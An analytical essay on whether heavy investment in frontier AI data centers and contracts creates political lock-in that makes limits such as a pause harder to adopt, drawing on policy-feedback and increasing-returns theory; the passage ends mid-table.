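# Policy feedback, increasing returns and the political lock-in of the AI industry

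## The claim that AI investment is becoming politically hard to reverse

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Training these models and running them for millions of users takes enormous numbers of specialized chips, which are housed in data centers. The largest data centers need as much electricity as a city. Google and Meta build many of their own, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. The buildout is the construction of data centers, chips and power supply, along with the contracts and debt that pay for it.

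Some economists and policy writers think investment in AI is making it politically harder to limit the technology's development. A limit here means a binding rule that restricts how, how fast or how far companies develop frontier AI. Limits range from mild, such as a duty to report safety tests, to severe, such as a pause in development. On this view, every year of investment adds people and firms with something to lose from a limit, until no government can realistically adopt one. This claim is separate from whether governments should adopt limits, and someone who thinks all limits are harmful could accept it and welcome the outcome.

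### The size of the buildout

Five companies do much of the spending. For 2026, Amazon expects capital expenditure (money for buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets) of $220 billion. Alphabet, which owns Google, expects up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion, and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, up to $88 billion. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, puts the total at as much as $828 billion, not far short of the roughly $1 trillion the United States spends on defense each year. The first four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). They plan to spend up to $740 billion in 2026, about 80% more. Several banks expect AI-related capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027. Most of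 these figures cover whole companies and include some spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses.

Most of these companies can no longer pay for all of it out of current income. In the third quarter of 2026, all of the five except Microsoft had negative free cash flow, meaning they spent more on capital investment than their operations brought in. The shortfall pushes companies to borrow, which gives people who never chose to bet on AI a stake in the outcome. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the companies' debt could raise the cost of capital for other businesses, and that a downturn among them could spread through the wider economy.

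The companies have also signed contracts that extend far beyond a single year's capital spending. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). About $1.3 trillion is for leases that have not yet started, some of which last 30 years, and $1.9 trillion is for other orders, including equipment and energy. Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times its figure a year earlier, and Meta for more than $800 billion. A similar count in July, which excluded Oracle, came to about $2.4 trillion.

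The $3 trillion total overstates what the five companies have committed to AI because it includes consumer hardware at Meta and content licenses at Alphabet and Amazon. *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site IT之家, points out that the total also leaves out existing leases and debt. It therefore understates what the companies owe. Adding it to the yearly figures would count many orders twice, since they will appear again as capital spending in later years.

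### Policies that create their own defenders

The idea that spending can build its own political support comes from the study of government programs. In 1935 the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote that "new policies create a new politics". Half a century later researchers named this effect policy feedback. While most accounts of a law begin with the politics that produced it, research on policy feedback examines how an existing policy affects later politics and, through it, the policy's own survival.

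Policy feedback can weaken a policy as well as strengthen it. *Protecting Soldiers and Mothers* (1992), Theda Skocpol's history of American social policy, describes both effects in the pensions that the federal government paid to Union veterans after the Civil War. As the pensions grew, the main veterans' organization, the Grand Army of the Republic, gained members and set up a committee in Washington to lobby Congress and the pension bureau. The veterans had become a constituency, a group that gains or loses from a policy or an investment and can act politically on that stake. But the pensions also became entangled in party patronage, which weakened support for them and held back the idea of a general old-age pension until the New Deal of the 1930s.

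If the propping-up goes far enough, the result is lock-in, a state in which no plausible coalition could bear the burden of changing course. The political scientist Paul Pierson tied this to what economists call increasing returns, a process in which each step along a path makes the next step in the same direction more attractive. Pierson (2000) wrote in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* that under such conditions some courses of action can become "almost impossible to reverse". Lock-in need not be permanent, because the burden of changing course can itself change.

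### Three meanings of "AI lock-in"

People who write about AI use "lock-in" to mean at least three things. The most familiar is commercial lock-in, in which one firm or technology comes to dominate the market. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* describes a loop in which more users bring more data, which improves the service and attracts more users. It also notes that business customers complain of high switching costs. Politics can produce the same result. In *Regulating AI*, the Stanford political economist Steven Callander (2025) argues that early entrants will lobby for standards that favor their own technical approach, and that later entrants, anticipating this, will copy that approach instead of trying another.

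"AI lock-in" can also mean that a policy favorable to AI, such as a tax break for data centers or faster permits for power plants, has become too hard to repeal, or that limits on frontier AI have become impossible to adopt.

Different kinds of lock-in are easy to confuse. In a single sentence, AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* lists customers stuck in one company's ecosystem, laws skewed in the industry's favor, co-opted political processes, and firms that tie their future to a national industrial strategy. All of these may be happening at once, but each can exist without the others. If a dozen evenly matched AI companies had customers who switched freely between them, no company would dominate, but all twelve might still fight a pause. Congress could repeal every data-center tax break without getting any closer to a rule on safety testing. It could also keep the tax breaks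 and make safety testing a condition of receiving them.

Only the claim that governments can no longer adopt limits bears directly on whether they can still restrain frontier AI. In the textbook case of policy feedback, veterans defended an existing law, whereas opponents of AI limits are mostly trying to keep one from passing. Where a bill has to clear several hurdles, as it does in the United States, they need to block it at only one. That may make this kind of lock-in easier to reach than the kind that protects a subsidy.

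### The argument, step by step

Callander argues that delay should favor the industry. A government can adopt the right rule for a stable, well-understood technology before the industry grows strong. But nobody yet knows the right rule for AI, and much of the harm will appear only once people use the technology widely, so the government has to let the industry grow in order to learn. Growth also gives the industry political influence, and by the time officials know what they want to forbid, they may no longer have the power to do so. Callander calls this a race between policymakers and a new interest group.

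Callander distinguishes an industry's political weight from its market value. He says political weight depends on how many votes the industry can deliver through its workforce and suppliers, how sympathetic the public finds it, how much money it has, and whether its voters live in places that decide elections. He cites the cryptocurrency industry as a warning because it turned high company valuations into the largest political contributions of the 2024 US election cycle. However, Callander's chapter offers reasoning without measuring the AI industry's power, and crypto is a single case from another industry.

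Set out in full, and with some premises that Callander leaves implicit, the lock-in argument runs like this:

1. Each round of investment in frontier AI raises the cost of changing course.
2. Those who gain from the investment are better organized than those who lose from it.
3. The gainers turn their stakes into influence over policy.
4. Resistance to limits grows faster than governments' capacity to impose them.

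Therefore the option of limiting frontier AI has a closing date.

That date is the end of the period in which a government could adopt a given limit and the limit would still work. The timing matters in a dispute among people who already favor a pause. Some of them want to save it for the last possible moment, when researchers would have the most advanced models to study, and they assume the public will tolerate a pause only once. *AI pause the case for ASAP* argues against waiting on the grounds that nobody can stop an industry at the exact moment they decide they need to, because slowing it down takes time. If the lock-in argument is sound, waiting also allows resistance to a pause to build up.

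### Where each premise could fail

A figure like $3 trillion supports the first premise less than it seems to, because it is a poor measure of what a change of course would destroy. In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, an essay about OpenAI, Leicht points out that much of the money consists of orders for chips that have not shipped and promises to pay for data centers that do not yet exist. Finished data centers could serve other uses, at a lower valuation, whereas a failed car maker's factories are expensive to convert. The losses would fall mainly on institutional investors. Leicht is writing about a market crash rather than a limit on AI, and a rule that barred certain uses of the chips might leave fewer second-best uses for them. Still, his point shows that the dollars committed are not enough to establish the costs of reversal. Those costs also depend on the kind of limit. A duty to report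 test results costs a company about the same whether it has signed ten leases or a thousand, while a pause could cut off the revenue that was going to pay for the leases.

On organization, the AI industry has plenty of money but little else on Callander's list. Detroit's car makers won a rescue in 2008–09 partly because they employed many people in Michigan, a state that presidential candidates need. Leicht notes that OpenAI employs comparatively few people, most of them in California, which candidates can largely ignore. AI companies are also unpopular, and opposition to the buildout may help the people who lose from it to organize.

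An AI company's influence can fail even when the stakes are huge. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for the company's financing. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, ruled out a bailout, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed away from the idea within days. Leicht judges that the episode made a future bailout harder to get, because the threat had worked best while it stayed implicit. The episode is weak evidence that the government could impose limits on AI companies, because it involved only one request for a favor, and refusing to rescue a company is much easier than limiting it.

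The fourth premise matters most, and people most often leave it unstated. It compares the resistance a particular limit would meet, *R*, with a government's capacity to overcome it, *C*, which includes legal authority, expert staff, public backing and knowledge of what rule to write. The first three premises give a reason to expect *R* to rise, but the conclusion also requires *R* to overtake *C* and stay ahead. If an accident or an election raised *C* sharply, a limit that had become politically impossible could become possible again. Governments can also raise *C* in advance. Callander, who thinks the problem hard "although not intractable", suggests creating a dedicated AI agency early, or separating the parts of the industry that hold the money from the parts that hold the jobs and the public's sympathy.

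*R* and *C* vary by limit and by country, so the closing date does too. An international agreement presumably has one of the earliest closing dates, because every government whose participation is essential must still be able to sign it.

### A theory of public programs, applied to private money

Policy feedback was a theory about pensions and health insurance, which governments pay for and legislatures can cut. The AI buildout is mostly private. Legislatures did not vote for Meta's leases and cannot repeal them, but investors can abandon the buildout without a vote, which cannot happen to a state pension.

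Policy feedback theory has been applied to private benefits before. Jacob Hacker found that in the United States, where employers provide much of the health insurance and many of the pensions, private benefits under public regulation build constituencies and expectations much as public programs do. But those benefits rested on tax rules and regulation from the start, and millions of households came to depend on them. For AI, the closest counterpart is the favorable treatment that developers need on permits, energy and the use of copyrighted data. Leicht thinks progress in the United States would slow or move abroad without it. Where such a policy exists, researchers can ask the usual question of whether it created defenders who would not otherwise have been there. If private money came first and lobbying followed, the process is closer to the ordinary growth of an interest group, and evidence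 about pensions is less useful for predicting how it will go.

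## Increasing returns: why early steps can raise the cost of changing course

The lock-in argument starts from the premise that each round of investment in frontier AI makes it harder to change course. Economists long assumed that most activity works the other way. When the price of oil jumps, people drill new wells and use less fuel, which brings the price back down. Each step away from the starting point is harder than the last, a pattern economists call diminishing returns. Under increasing returns, each step makes the next one easier, so a course that began barely ahead of its rivals can end up far ahead.

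Political scientists call such processes path-dependent, although many use the term more loosely to mean only that earlier events affect later ones. Pierson reserves it for processes in which each step makes further steps in the same direction more likely. For example, if the AI buildout angered voters so much that they elected a government to stop it, earlier events would have shaped later ones, but the process would not have shown increasing returns.

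### A worked example with an urn

Pierson illustrates the idea with a Pólya urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another of the same color, and repeats this until the urn is full.

The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of drawing red again is 2/3. After a second red, it is 3/4. The chance of three reds in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. The chance of three heads in a row with a fair coin is only 1/8, because earlier tosses don't change the odds.

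As the urn fills, each new ball changes the share of red balls less, and the share settles at a level determined by chance. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, the final share of red is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 percent.

No single run is predictable, but over many runs red's average final share equals its share at the start. One extra red ball at the start therefore raises red's expected final share from 1/2 to 2/3, a gain of about 17 percentage points. Adding the same ball once the urn holds 50 red and 50 black raises it from 1/2 to 51/101, a gain of about half a percentage point.

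The urn model leaves out the cost of changing course because it involves no choices. It also usually ends with a mixture of colors, whereas lock-in means one course has displaced the other.

### When people adopt what they would not have chosen

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), by the economist W. Brian Arthur, models how people choose between two new technologies, A and B, that compete to replace an old one. People arrive one at a time in random order, and each adopts whichever technology benefits them more at that moment and keeps it. Half of them, type R, naturally prefer A, and the other half, type S, prefer B. But both technologies improve as more people use them, so the benefit of adopting one also depends on how many people have already adopted it.

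For a type-S adopter, A pays *a_S* + *s* × *n_A* and B pays *b_S* + *s* × *n_B*. Here *a_S* and *b_S* are what each technology is worth to that person with no other users, *n_A* and *n_B* are the numbers who have already adopted each, and *s* is the gain from each earlier adopter. Type S switches to A when

*n_A* − *n_B* > (*b_S* − *a_S*) / *s*.

For type S to choose A, A's lead in adopters must exceed the strength of S's preference for B divided by the gain per adopter. If S values B at 10 points more than A, and each earlier adopter adds 0.5 points, A must lead by more than 10 / 0.5 = 20 adopters.

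| A's lead over B, in adopters | A's payoff minus B's, for type S | What type S adopts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | B |
| 10 | −5 | B |
| 20 | 0 | either |
| 21 | +0.5 | A |
| 50 | +15 | A |
| 100 | +40 | A |

Once A is 21 ahead, everyone who arrives adopts it, whatever their own taste, and each arrival adds to the lead. B never recovers.

The last rows of the table give "the cost of changing course" an exact meaning. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the working paper that preceded the article, Arthur pointed out that small taxes and subsidies stop working after lock-in because the gap in payoffs keeps widening. Early on, a subsidy of 5 points for anyone who adopts B raises type S's threshold from 20 to 30, which gives B more time for chance to favor it. When A leads by 100, the same subsidy changes nobody's decision because A is still 35 points ahead.

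Arthur advised governments that know which technology they want to favor it from the outset. He conceded that governments often do not know, and that exploring many untried technologies is also expensive. Callander describes a similar problem for AI, where officials have to let the industry grow before they can learn what to forbid.

Pierson lists four consequences that Arthur drew from increasing returns. Nobody can predict the outcome. The process becomes harder to shift the further it goes. Early accidents do not cancel out the way they would in a long run of coin tosses. The option that wins may be worse in the long run than one that lost. Arthur's example of this last consequence is the car. He thought steam might have served better than gasoline with equal development, but gasoline pulled ahead between 1896 and 1898, when one or two gasoline designs were temporarily better. The economists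 Liebowitz and Margolis dispute that markets often make correctable mistakes of this kind. The lock-in argument about AI does not depend on such mistakes, since a course can be hard to leave whether or not it was the best one.

Lock-in is not inevitable in the model. If the gain per adopter were 0.01 instead of 0.5, A would need a lead of more than 1,000 before type S switched. Arthur also found that both technologies can coexist if the gains level off as a technology matures. The model has no owners of A or B who could cut prices to win customers or lobby for favorable rules, as AI companies do.

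### Where increasing returns come from

Arthur traced increasing returns to four sources. The first is large fixed costs. If a plant is expensive to build, its cost per unit falls as it produces more, so its owner has good reason to stick with it. The second is learning, as people get better at using a complicated system and their experience leads to improvements in it. The third is coordination, which matters when something is worth more if others use it too, especially if it depends on linked infrastructure. For example, more cars bring more roads and filling stations, which bring more cars. The fourth is adaptive expectations, in which people back the option they expect to win and so help it to win.

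Pierson argues that these sources operate at least as widely in politics as in markets, and he names four features of politics that favor them. One is that political goals usually require many people to act together. Joining a new party makes sense only if enough others join, and organizing them takes a lot of effort before it achieves anything. Groups that have already made that effort tend to last. Pierson cites a study in which Skocpol tracked American voluntary associations that had ever enrolled more than 1% of the population, or half that for groups open to only one sex. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that threshold for at least five decades. Ten were still above it when she wrote, but the other 30 had fallen below it.

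Politics also has many institutions that bind people whether or not they agree. Citizens cannot easily leave the tax system the way an employee with a bad boss can look for another job, so they build skills, careers and plans around the rules they have. Authority adds a mechanism missing from Arthur's list. Whoever holds power can use it to rewrite the rules and gain more, and a small advantage may grow until the losing side stops fighting openly. Mistaken beliefs can also survive for a long time in politics, because voters have no prices from which to learn that a policy is failing, and it is hard to work out which part of a complicated system is to blame.

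Politics mostly lacks the mechanisms that correct a bad course in markets. A badly run firm loses customers to its rivals, but a failing agency seldom has a rival that could replace it, and officials learn slowly because they can barely measure their results. Politicians also have short time horizons. In 1981 an adviser urged David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, to deal with Social Security's long-term finances. Stockman declined to spend political capital on a problem that would arise in 2010, which he called "some other guy's problem." Political institutions are also biased toward the status quo. People who write laws and constitutions often deliberately make them hard to change, either to constrain opponents or to make their own promises believable.

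Politicians' short time horizons make limits on AI harder to pass, because investors and workers would feel the costs before the next election, while the harm prevented might be years away. The bias toward the status quo also makes new limits hard to pass, but once a legislature has passed one, the same hurdles make it hard to repeal.

Pierson thinks societies still change under these conditions, but within bounds until something erodes whatever was reproducing the old course. In a footnote he adds that governments can sometimes make everyone switch at once, as Britain's did in moving to the metric system. He considers this a modest case because the switch itself was fairly easy and the main difficulty was getting everyone to do it together.

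### Carbon lock-in

Fossil fuel is the closest earlier case of an industry bound up in this way with the institutions around it. In *Understanding carbon lock-in*, Unruh (2000) asked why industrial economies kept burning coal, oil and gas when cleaner and sometimes cheaper options existed. He argued that firms, professions, schools, clubs and government agencies grow up around a large technology and come to depend on it. He called the technology and these institutions together a techno-institutional complex.

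The gasoline car shows how such a complex forms. In 1885 it looked like the least promising replacement for the horse because it was noisy, dangerous and complicated. Cheap fuel and some luck gave it a lead over steam and electric cars, and mass production widened the lead. The YMCA and automobile clubs set up schools to train mechanics, and universities opened departments of highway engineering. A lobby that included makers of cement, rubber and paving bricks pressed the government for roads, and the new roads made cars more useful.

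Between 1952 and 1995, American companies paid for nearly 90% of their investment out of their own earnings. They tended to invest in what they already did well, which reinforced their existing course. Until recently, the largest AI companies also funded their investment mostly from earnings, but they now borrow for part of the buildout. Lenders could therefore interrupt a self-reinforcing cycle that would have continued if the companies had relied on their own earnings.

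*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) describes AI in terms close to Unruh's. It treats chips, data centers, energy networks and the specialized workers who maintain them as parts of one regime, which determines who has access to AI and who depends on whom.

Lock-in depends heavily on how long equipment lasts. *Carbon Lock-In* (Seto, Davis and colleagues, 2016) reviews estimates that the world's existing power plants would emit 307 billion metric tons of carbon dioxide over the rest of their lives if each runs for 40 years in all, but 98 billion if each runs for 20. Equipment with a shorter life is not always easier to replace early, however. One assessment in the review found that a carbon tax of up to $100 a ton could be enough to replace coal plants early, while gasoline cars, which wear out much sooner, would need a tax of more than $1,000.

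Unruh regarded carbon lock-in as persistent, not permanent. In a sequel, Unruh (2002) argued that escaping it may require forces from outside the system.

The comparison with AI fails in one important respect, because climate policy tries to replace one technology with another, so the cost of changing course includes building the replacement. A limit on frontier AI should be cheaper because it needs no replacement. Companies could keep running their existing models while a rule held back the next ones. But without a replacement, AI limits also lack the kind of ally that climate policy has in the makers of wind turbines and solar panels, who profit when fossil fuel use falls.

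### Data centers and the cost of leaving them idle

Fixed costs have the firmest evidence in AI of Arthur's sources of increasing returns. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), a developer needs advanced chips, large datasets, specialized staff, electricity and cloud computing before a frontier model can earn anything. Some of the cost falls on the power system. Gui and Dai (2026), in *Power Couple?*, cite International Energy Agency figures that data centers of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, roughly 1.5% of the world's total. The agency projects that their use will more than double by 2030. Gui and Dai also cite reports of utilities that have postponed closing fossil-fuel plants or commissioned new gas plants to serve data centers. A utility that builds a plant for a data center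 then has its own interest in keeping that data center busy.

Past investment makes changing course harder because it continues to yield benefits, while an alternative may need large new investments before it yields as much. The money already spent does not create increasing returns by itself. Pierson warns against describing path dependence as a matter of sunk costs, because economists use that term for spending that cannot be recovered and should not affect later decisions. For AI, the relevant question is how much of a data center's future income a particular limit would take away.

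How much a pause would cost a data center's owner depends partly on the building's age. Seto and colleagues distinguish two losses that a power plant's owner can suffer when the plant closes early. If the plant has not yet earned back its construction cost, the owner is left with a stranded investment. If it has, the owner loses only future profits. By the same reasoning, a pause would cost a data center's owner most when the building is new, and less with each year of income. Across the industry, the cost of a pause keeps rising only while companies add facilities faster than the old ones earn back their construction costs. With capital spending up about 80% in a year, they almost certainly are. If spending fell, the cost of a pause would eventually begin to fall too, probably sooner than in the coal industry, because chips have much shorter lives than power plants.

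Fixed costs therefore create strong resistance to a pause as long as the buildout continues, but little resistance to milder limits such as reporting duties. Even under a cap on the size of new models, companies could still run existing models for customers. Fixed costs also make it harder to switch supplier, since few companies can afford to enter the market.

Rising input prices work against increasing returns. Arthur noted that hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as it spreads, because suitable dam sites become scarce, and that any technology can bid up the price of its inputs. Electricity may be such an input for AI. In Gui and Dai's model, a developer pushes to the frontier, even on fossil power, if the market value of better AI grows at least as fast as the energy it requires; otherwise, energy costs limit expansion. Gui and Dai think the market near today's frontier may favor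 expansion, but value may not keep pace with energy needs.

### What users and developers learn

Businesses that use AI to write software have to learn how to instruct it and organize work around it. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) calls one possible result "software production lock-in", in which a company builds up skills, tools and procedures that suit a particular supplier's model, and switching to another becomes technically difficult and unattractive. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) connects this with an older finding about switching costs, that suppliers invest in winning customers and then profit from them once leaving is expensive.

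There is little evidence that such costs are already large. The R Street Institute's account of high switching costs relies on what business users say, and explaining how companies can become dependent does not show how many are. Suppliers also learn from their users' data, but this too favors one supplier over another.

Learning would make a limit more disruptive only if the limit took away something people had learned to use. A rule against AI-written software in hospitals would do that, but a pause on training more capable models would leave everyone's skills as useful as before. Learning among users is therefore a weak source of resistance to most limits on frontier AI.

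Unruh describes how the expertise that makes a company successful can become a handicap when a new technology arrives, and how firms often respond by working harder on the old one. AI researchers who have spent their careers making models larger and more capable would have a similar reason to oppose a rule that made those skills less valuable. They know the subject well and officials may listen to them, but there are few of them.

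### Shared software, cloud contracts and common standards

Coordination effects are easiest to see where many products have to work together. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* reports that European competition authorities have identified several ways AI customers or competitors could become locked in: through computing power, cloud services, data, distribution channels and poor compatibility between systems. It also lists developments that reduce dependence on any one supplier. Running a model has become cheaper, smaller models have improved the choice, and companies can rent computing power or download open-weight models, whose parameters are published for others to use. Companies still depend on advanced chips and the largest clouds, however. Coordination effects therefore look fairly weak for AI models and stronger for the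 hardware and clouds they run on.

Long contracts can lead companies that depend on each other to resist a limit on AI development. An AI company that has agreed to rent computing power for years may still owe the money if a pause leaves it with little use for that power, unless the contract makes an exception. The cloud company may in turn have borrowed money or signed leases because it expected that income. A pause would then threaten the finances of several companies, including some that don't train frontier models. This effect is strong when contracts are long and can't be ended early.

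Compatibility problems, by contrast, are ones governments are best placed to solve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes how British railways fought a "gauge war" over the distance between the rails until Parliament settled it with the Gauge Act of 1846. A common safety test for AI models could work similarly, because a company that might not want to bear the burden alone would mind it less if its rivals had to do the same. However, Arthur names the narrow gauge of Britain's railroads as an example of lock-in, so a standard that ends one dispute may be hard to improve later.

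Supplier lock-in makes it politically harder to withdraw a dangerous model that is already in wide use. Suppose a regulator orders a developer to withdraw such a model. Customers who can move to another model within days would face little disruption, but those whose software works only with the withdrawn model would become a constituency against the order. A regulator that foresees this may hesitate to issue it. Rules that made it easier to switch between models would reduce that resistance, even if legislators adopted them only to promote competition.

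No government can order all countries to move together. Arthur's model therefore fits international decisions better than the example of the metric system does, because governments decide one by one and each looks at what the others have done. If most countries leave AI unrestricted, a government that would prefer a limit may hold back for fear of losing investment. But if a limit becomes more attractive to each government as others adopt it, a few early adopters could bring reluctant countries closer to switching.

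## Objections to path-dependence theory and whether AI lock-in is overstated

Some economists doubt that markets stay on a bad course for long when a better one is available. Some political scientists accept that institutions last but doubt that increasing returns are the reason. Both doubts apply to AI, where it is much easier to argue convincingly that the industry is growing too strong to limit than to say what evidence would disprove this.

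### Markets and avoidable mistakes

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, divide path dependence into three degrees. First-degree path dependence means only that an early choice has lasting effects. Someone who starts parting their hair on the left may do so for life and lose nothing by it. Under second-degree path dependence, people make the best choice they can with what they know, but later learn that another would have been better. Under third-degree path dependence, people end up with a worse outcome even though they could feasibly have recognized and reached a better one.

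The contest between the VHS and Beta video formats could fit any of the three kinds of path dependence. If the formats were equally good, the victory of VHS was arbitrary but harmless. If Beta later proved better in ways nobody could have foreseen, buyers had reason for regret but had not chosen badly. The market failed only if buyers could have known that Beta was better and could have arranged to adopt it together. Liebowitz and Margolis deny that VHS was worse.

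Critics of path-dependence theory argue that path dependence challenges standard economics only when it leads to avoidable mistakes, and that markets make these rare. People who lose from a bad arrangement have a reason to look for a better one, and whoever finds it can often profit. Patents and capital markets let investors support a technology that will pay off late, so it can survive without immediate success.

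The best-known dispute concerns the QWERTY keyboard. In 1985 the economist Paul David argued that typists were stuck with a layout much worse than the one August Dvorak had designed. Nobody trained on Dvorak keyboards because the machines were hard to find, and the machines were hard to find because nobody trained on them. David repeated a claim that a typist who switched would recover the cost of retraining within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis disputed the evidence in 1990. If the ten-day figure was right, it is also unclear why QWERTY persisted, since any employer with a room full of typists could have bought the machines, retrained the staff and come out ahead within a month. The example has survived the criticism, and Sydow et al. (2009) still described the rival layouts as technically more efficient and found it puzzling that none had seriously challenged QWERTY.

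Pierson, whose reply doesn't rely on the keyboard example, grants that avoidability is a sensible standard for policymakers, who can't correct a mistake nobody can identify. But political scientists also want to explain why a society ended up where it did, and for that purpose an unavoidable mistake matters as much as an avoidable one. He also thinks the market remedies mostly fail outside markets, since nobody can patent a better constitution or raise venture capital for one. Even within the economy, some gains go to people other than the investor, as when a new firm in Silicon Valley attracts skilled workers whom its neighbors can then hire.

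For AI, the market remedies should work best on mistakes that cost investors money. If companies build too many data centers, their shareholders and lenders will lose money and stop paying for more. Investors have much less reason to change course when the harm falls on people who neither buy nor invest in AI, which is the harm most limits are meant to prevent. Liebowitz and Margolis acknowledge that markets can fail when the people affected cannot coordinate or are not yet born, but warn that a problem private action cannot solve may have no other solution either.

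Their distinction also separates two complaints about AI that people often confuse. Callander's officials let the industry grow because they do not yet know what to forbid, and they may come to regret it without having made an avoidable mistake. The mistake may be avoidable if several governments would accept a common limit but each waits for the others. Anyone who makes this second complaint has to describe an agreement those governments could have reached.

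### Power, outside shocks and hidden conflict

Schwartz's working paper *Path Dependence* rejects the analogy between political institutions and technologies. He argues that increasing returns rarely explain why institutions last, and that powerful groups keep them in place until outside shocks bring them down. If he is right, Arthur's model may describe competing technologies well, but it is a poor guide to politics.

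Increasing returns do sometimes occur in policy. Kay (2005), in *A critique of the use of path dependency in policy studies*, describes a British case much like Arthur's model. After 1997 the government piloted several ways of organizing family doctors and other primary care. One became popular early through a series of accidents, though it had no particular advantage over the others. Its popularity made it easier for the next groups to adopt, and the government eventually made it the template for everyone. A safety test for AI models could spread in the same way, so increasing returns could help limits on AI as well as hinder them.

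Kay warns against looking only for increasing returns. He lists other reasons why policies last, including contracts that are expensive to change, rules that strengthen some interest groups at the expense of others, and investment in the government's own administration. All of these involve deliberate choices whose switching costs people could foresee. The AI buildout fits this pattern better than it fits Arthur's account of small accidents whose effects grow, because companies that sign 30-year leases know that changing course will be expensive.

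Pierson argues that power can also be a source of increasing returns when those who hold it use it to gain more. This answers Schwartz only where power does grow that way. An industry that starts out strong and is equally strong ten years later may block every limit on it in the meantime, but not because of increasing returns.

A second group of critics objects that path dependence can explain stability but not change. Peters, Pierre and King (2005), in *The Politics of Path Dependency*, add that it hides conflict, because a policy can look settled while people are still fighting over it. According to Marsh, Batters and Savigny, in *Historical Institutionalism*, Peters has also complained that the idea cannot be falsified, since its users do not say how far a policy must stray from its path before the explanation fails. They reply that he is attacking a static version of the theory that few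 scholars hold, and applying a standard of science that many of them reject. That may be a fair defense of historians, but it does little to help anyone judge whether a prediction about AI is true.

Kay's account of British public housing offers a better reply, because it shows that one part of a policy can be stuck while the whole is transformed. From the mid-1970s, central governments tried repeatedly to control public housing rents and failed, often because local authorities kept using rent-setting methods from just after the Second World War. Yet the share of households renting from a local council fell from 34% in 1981 to 14% in 2002, helped by a policy that let tenants buy their homes. Similarly, tax breaks for data centers could be very hard to repeal in a country that also adopts strict rules on what companies may train inside them.

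Writers on AI risk have made the mistake these critics describe. *Why do we need social singularity?* examines two accounts, by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, in which humans gradually lose control of society to AI. Both include feedback that worsens the danger but leave out feedback that would limit it, so society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The lock-in argument makes the same mistake if it counts the supporters that AI investment creates but not the opponents.

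### What a claim of lock-in has to show

Stability alone is weak evidence of lock-in. As Kay points out, people may repeat a choice because they still prefer it. If Congress declines every year for ten years to pause AI development, earlier decisions may have constrained its members, or they may simply not want a pause. To show constraint, a researcher has to show that those decisions had made a pause unworkable.

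Durand and Vergne (2010), in *The missing link between the theory and empirics of path dependence*, doubt that historical case studies can establish path dependence. They argue that scholars confuse a self-reinforcing process with the lock-in it may produce, and then infer the process from the result. They recommend simulations, experiments and counterfactual studies of what would have happened under different conditions. But researchers cannot repeat the 2020s with less investment in AI, and a simulation shows only what follows from its assumptions. Kay defends a looser standard, which accepts an explanation if it accounts for the facts better than any rival does. That standard seems reasonable for AI, provided the rivals include "the industry was always powerful" and "voters never wanted it".

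These criticisms suggest three tests for a claim that a limit on AI is becoming locked out:

1. **Mechanism.** The claim identifies who gains from each further step and how that gain makes this particular limit harder to adopt.
2. **Rising cost.** The cost of changing course has grown between two dates. A high cost on one date is not enough.
3. **Counterfactual.** There is good reason to think the same limit would have been easier to adopt earlier.

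The argument that lock-in makes a pause harder to impose has a plausible mechanism, because a pause threatens the income that companies need to pay for chips and leases. The cost of a pause probably also rises over time, as long as the buildout keeps accelerating. The same argument about reporting duties has neither a mechanism nor a rising cost, since filing a report costs no more as the buildout grows.

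It is harder to know whether governments could have restrained the industry more easily at an earlier stage. In March 2023, when the buildout was far smaller, an open letter organized by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Many AI researchers signed it, but no government imposed a pause. Less money was at stake then, but the public was also less concerned and governments had less expertise. This one failed appeal counts against the idea that governments missed an easy opportunity, though later attempts could still be harder.

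Comparing places may be more informative than comparing years. Suppose two American states with similar politics consider the same AI rule, and only one of them has many data centers. If legislators from districts with data centers oppose the rule much more often than those from similar districts without them, that would be evidence that the buildout creates resistance to regulation. The comparison would miss influence that works through Washington or the national stock market. It could also mislead, because companies may choose to build where politicians already favor them.

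### Why the cause of resistance affects timing

Two industries can look equally strong today but call for opposite advice about when to act. The table below compares an industry that is powerful from the start with one that gains strength each year it stays on its course. A government can adopt a limit if its capacity exceeds the industry's resistance. The numbers are invented and the units are arbitrary.

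| Year | Resistance from an industry that was always strong | Resistance from an industry that gains strength | Government's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 20 | 45 |
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 45 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 45 |
| 3 | 60 | 50 | 45 |
| 4 | 60 | 60 | 45 |

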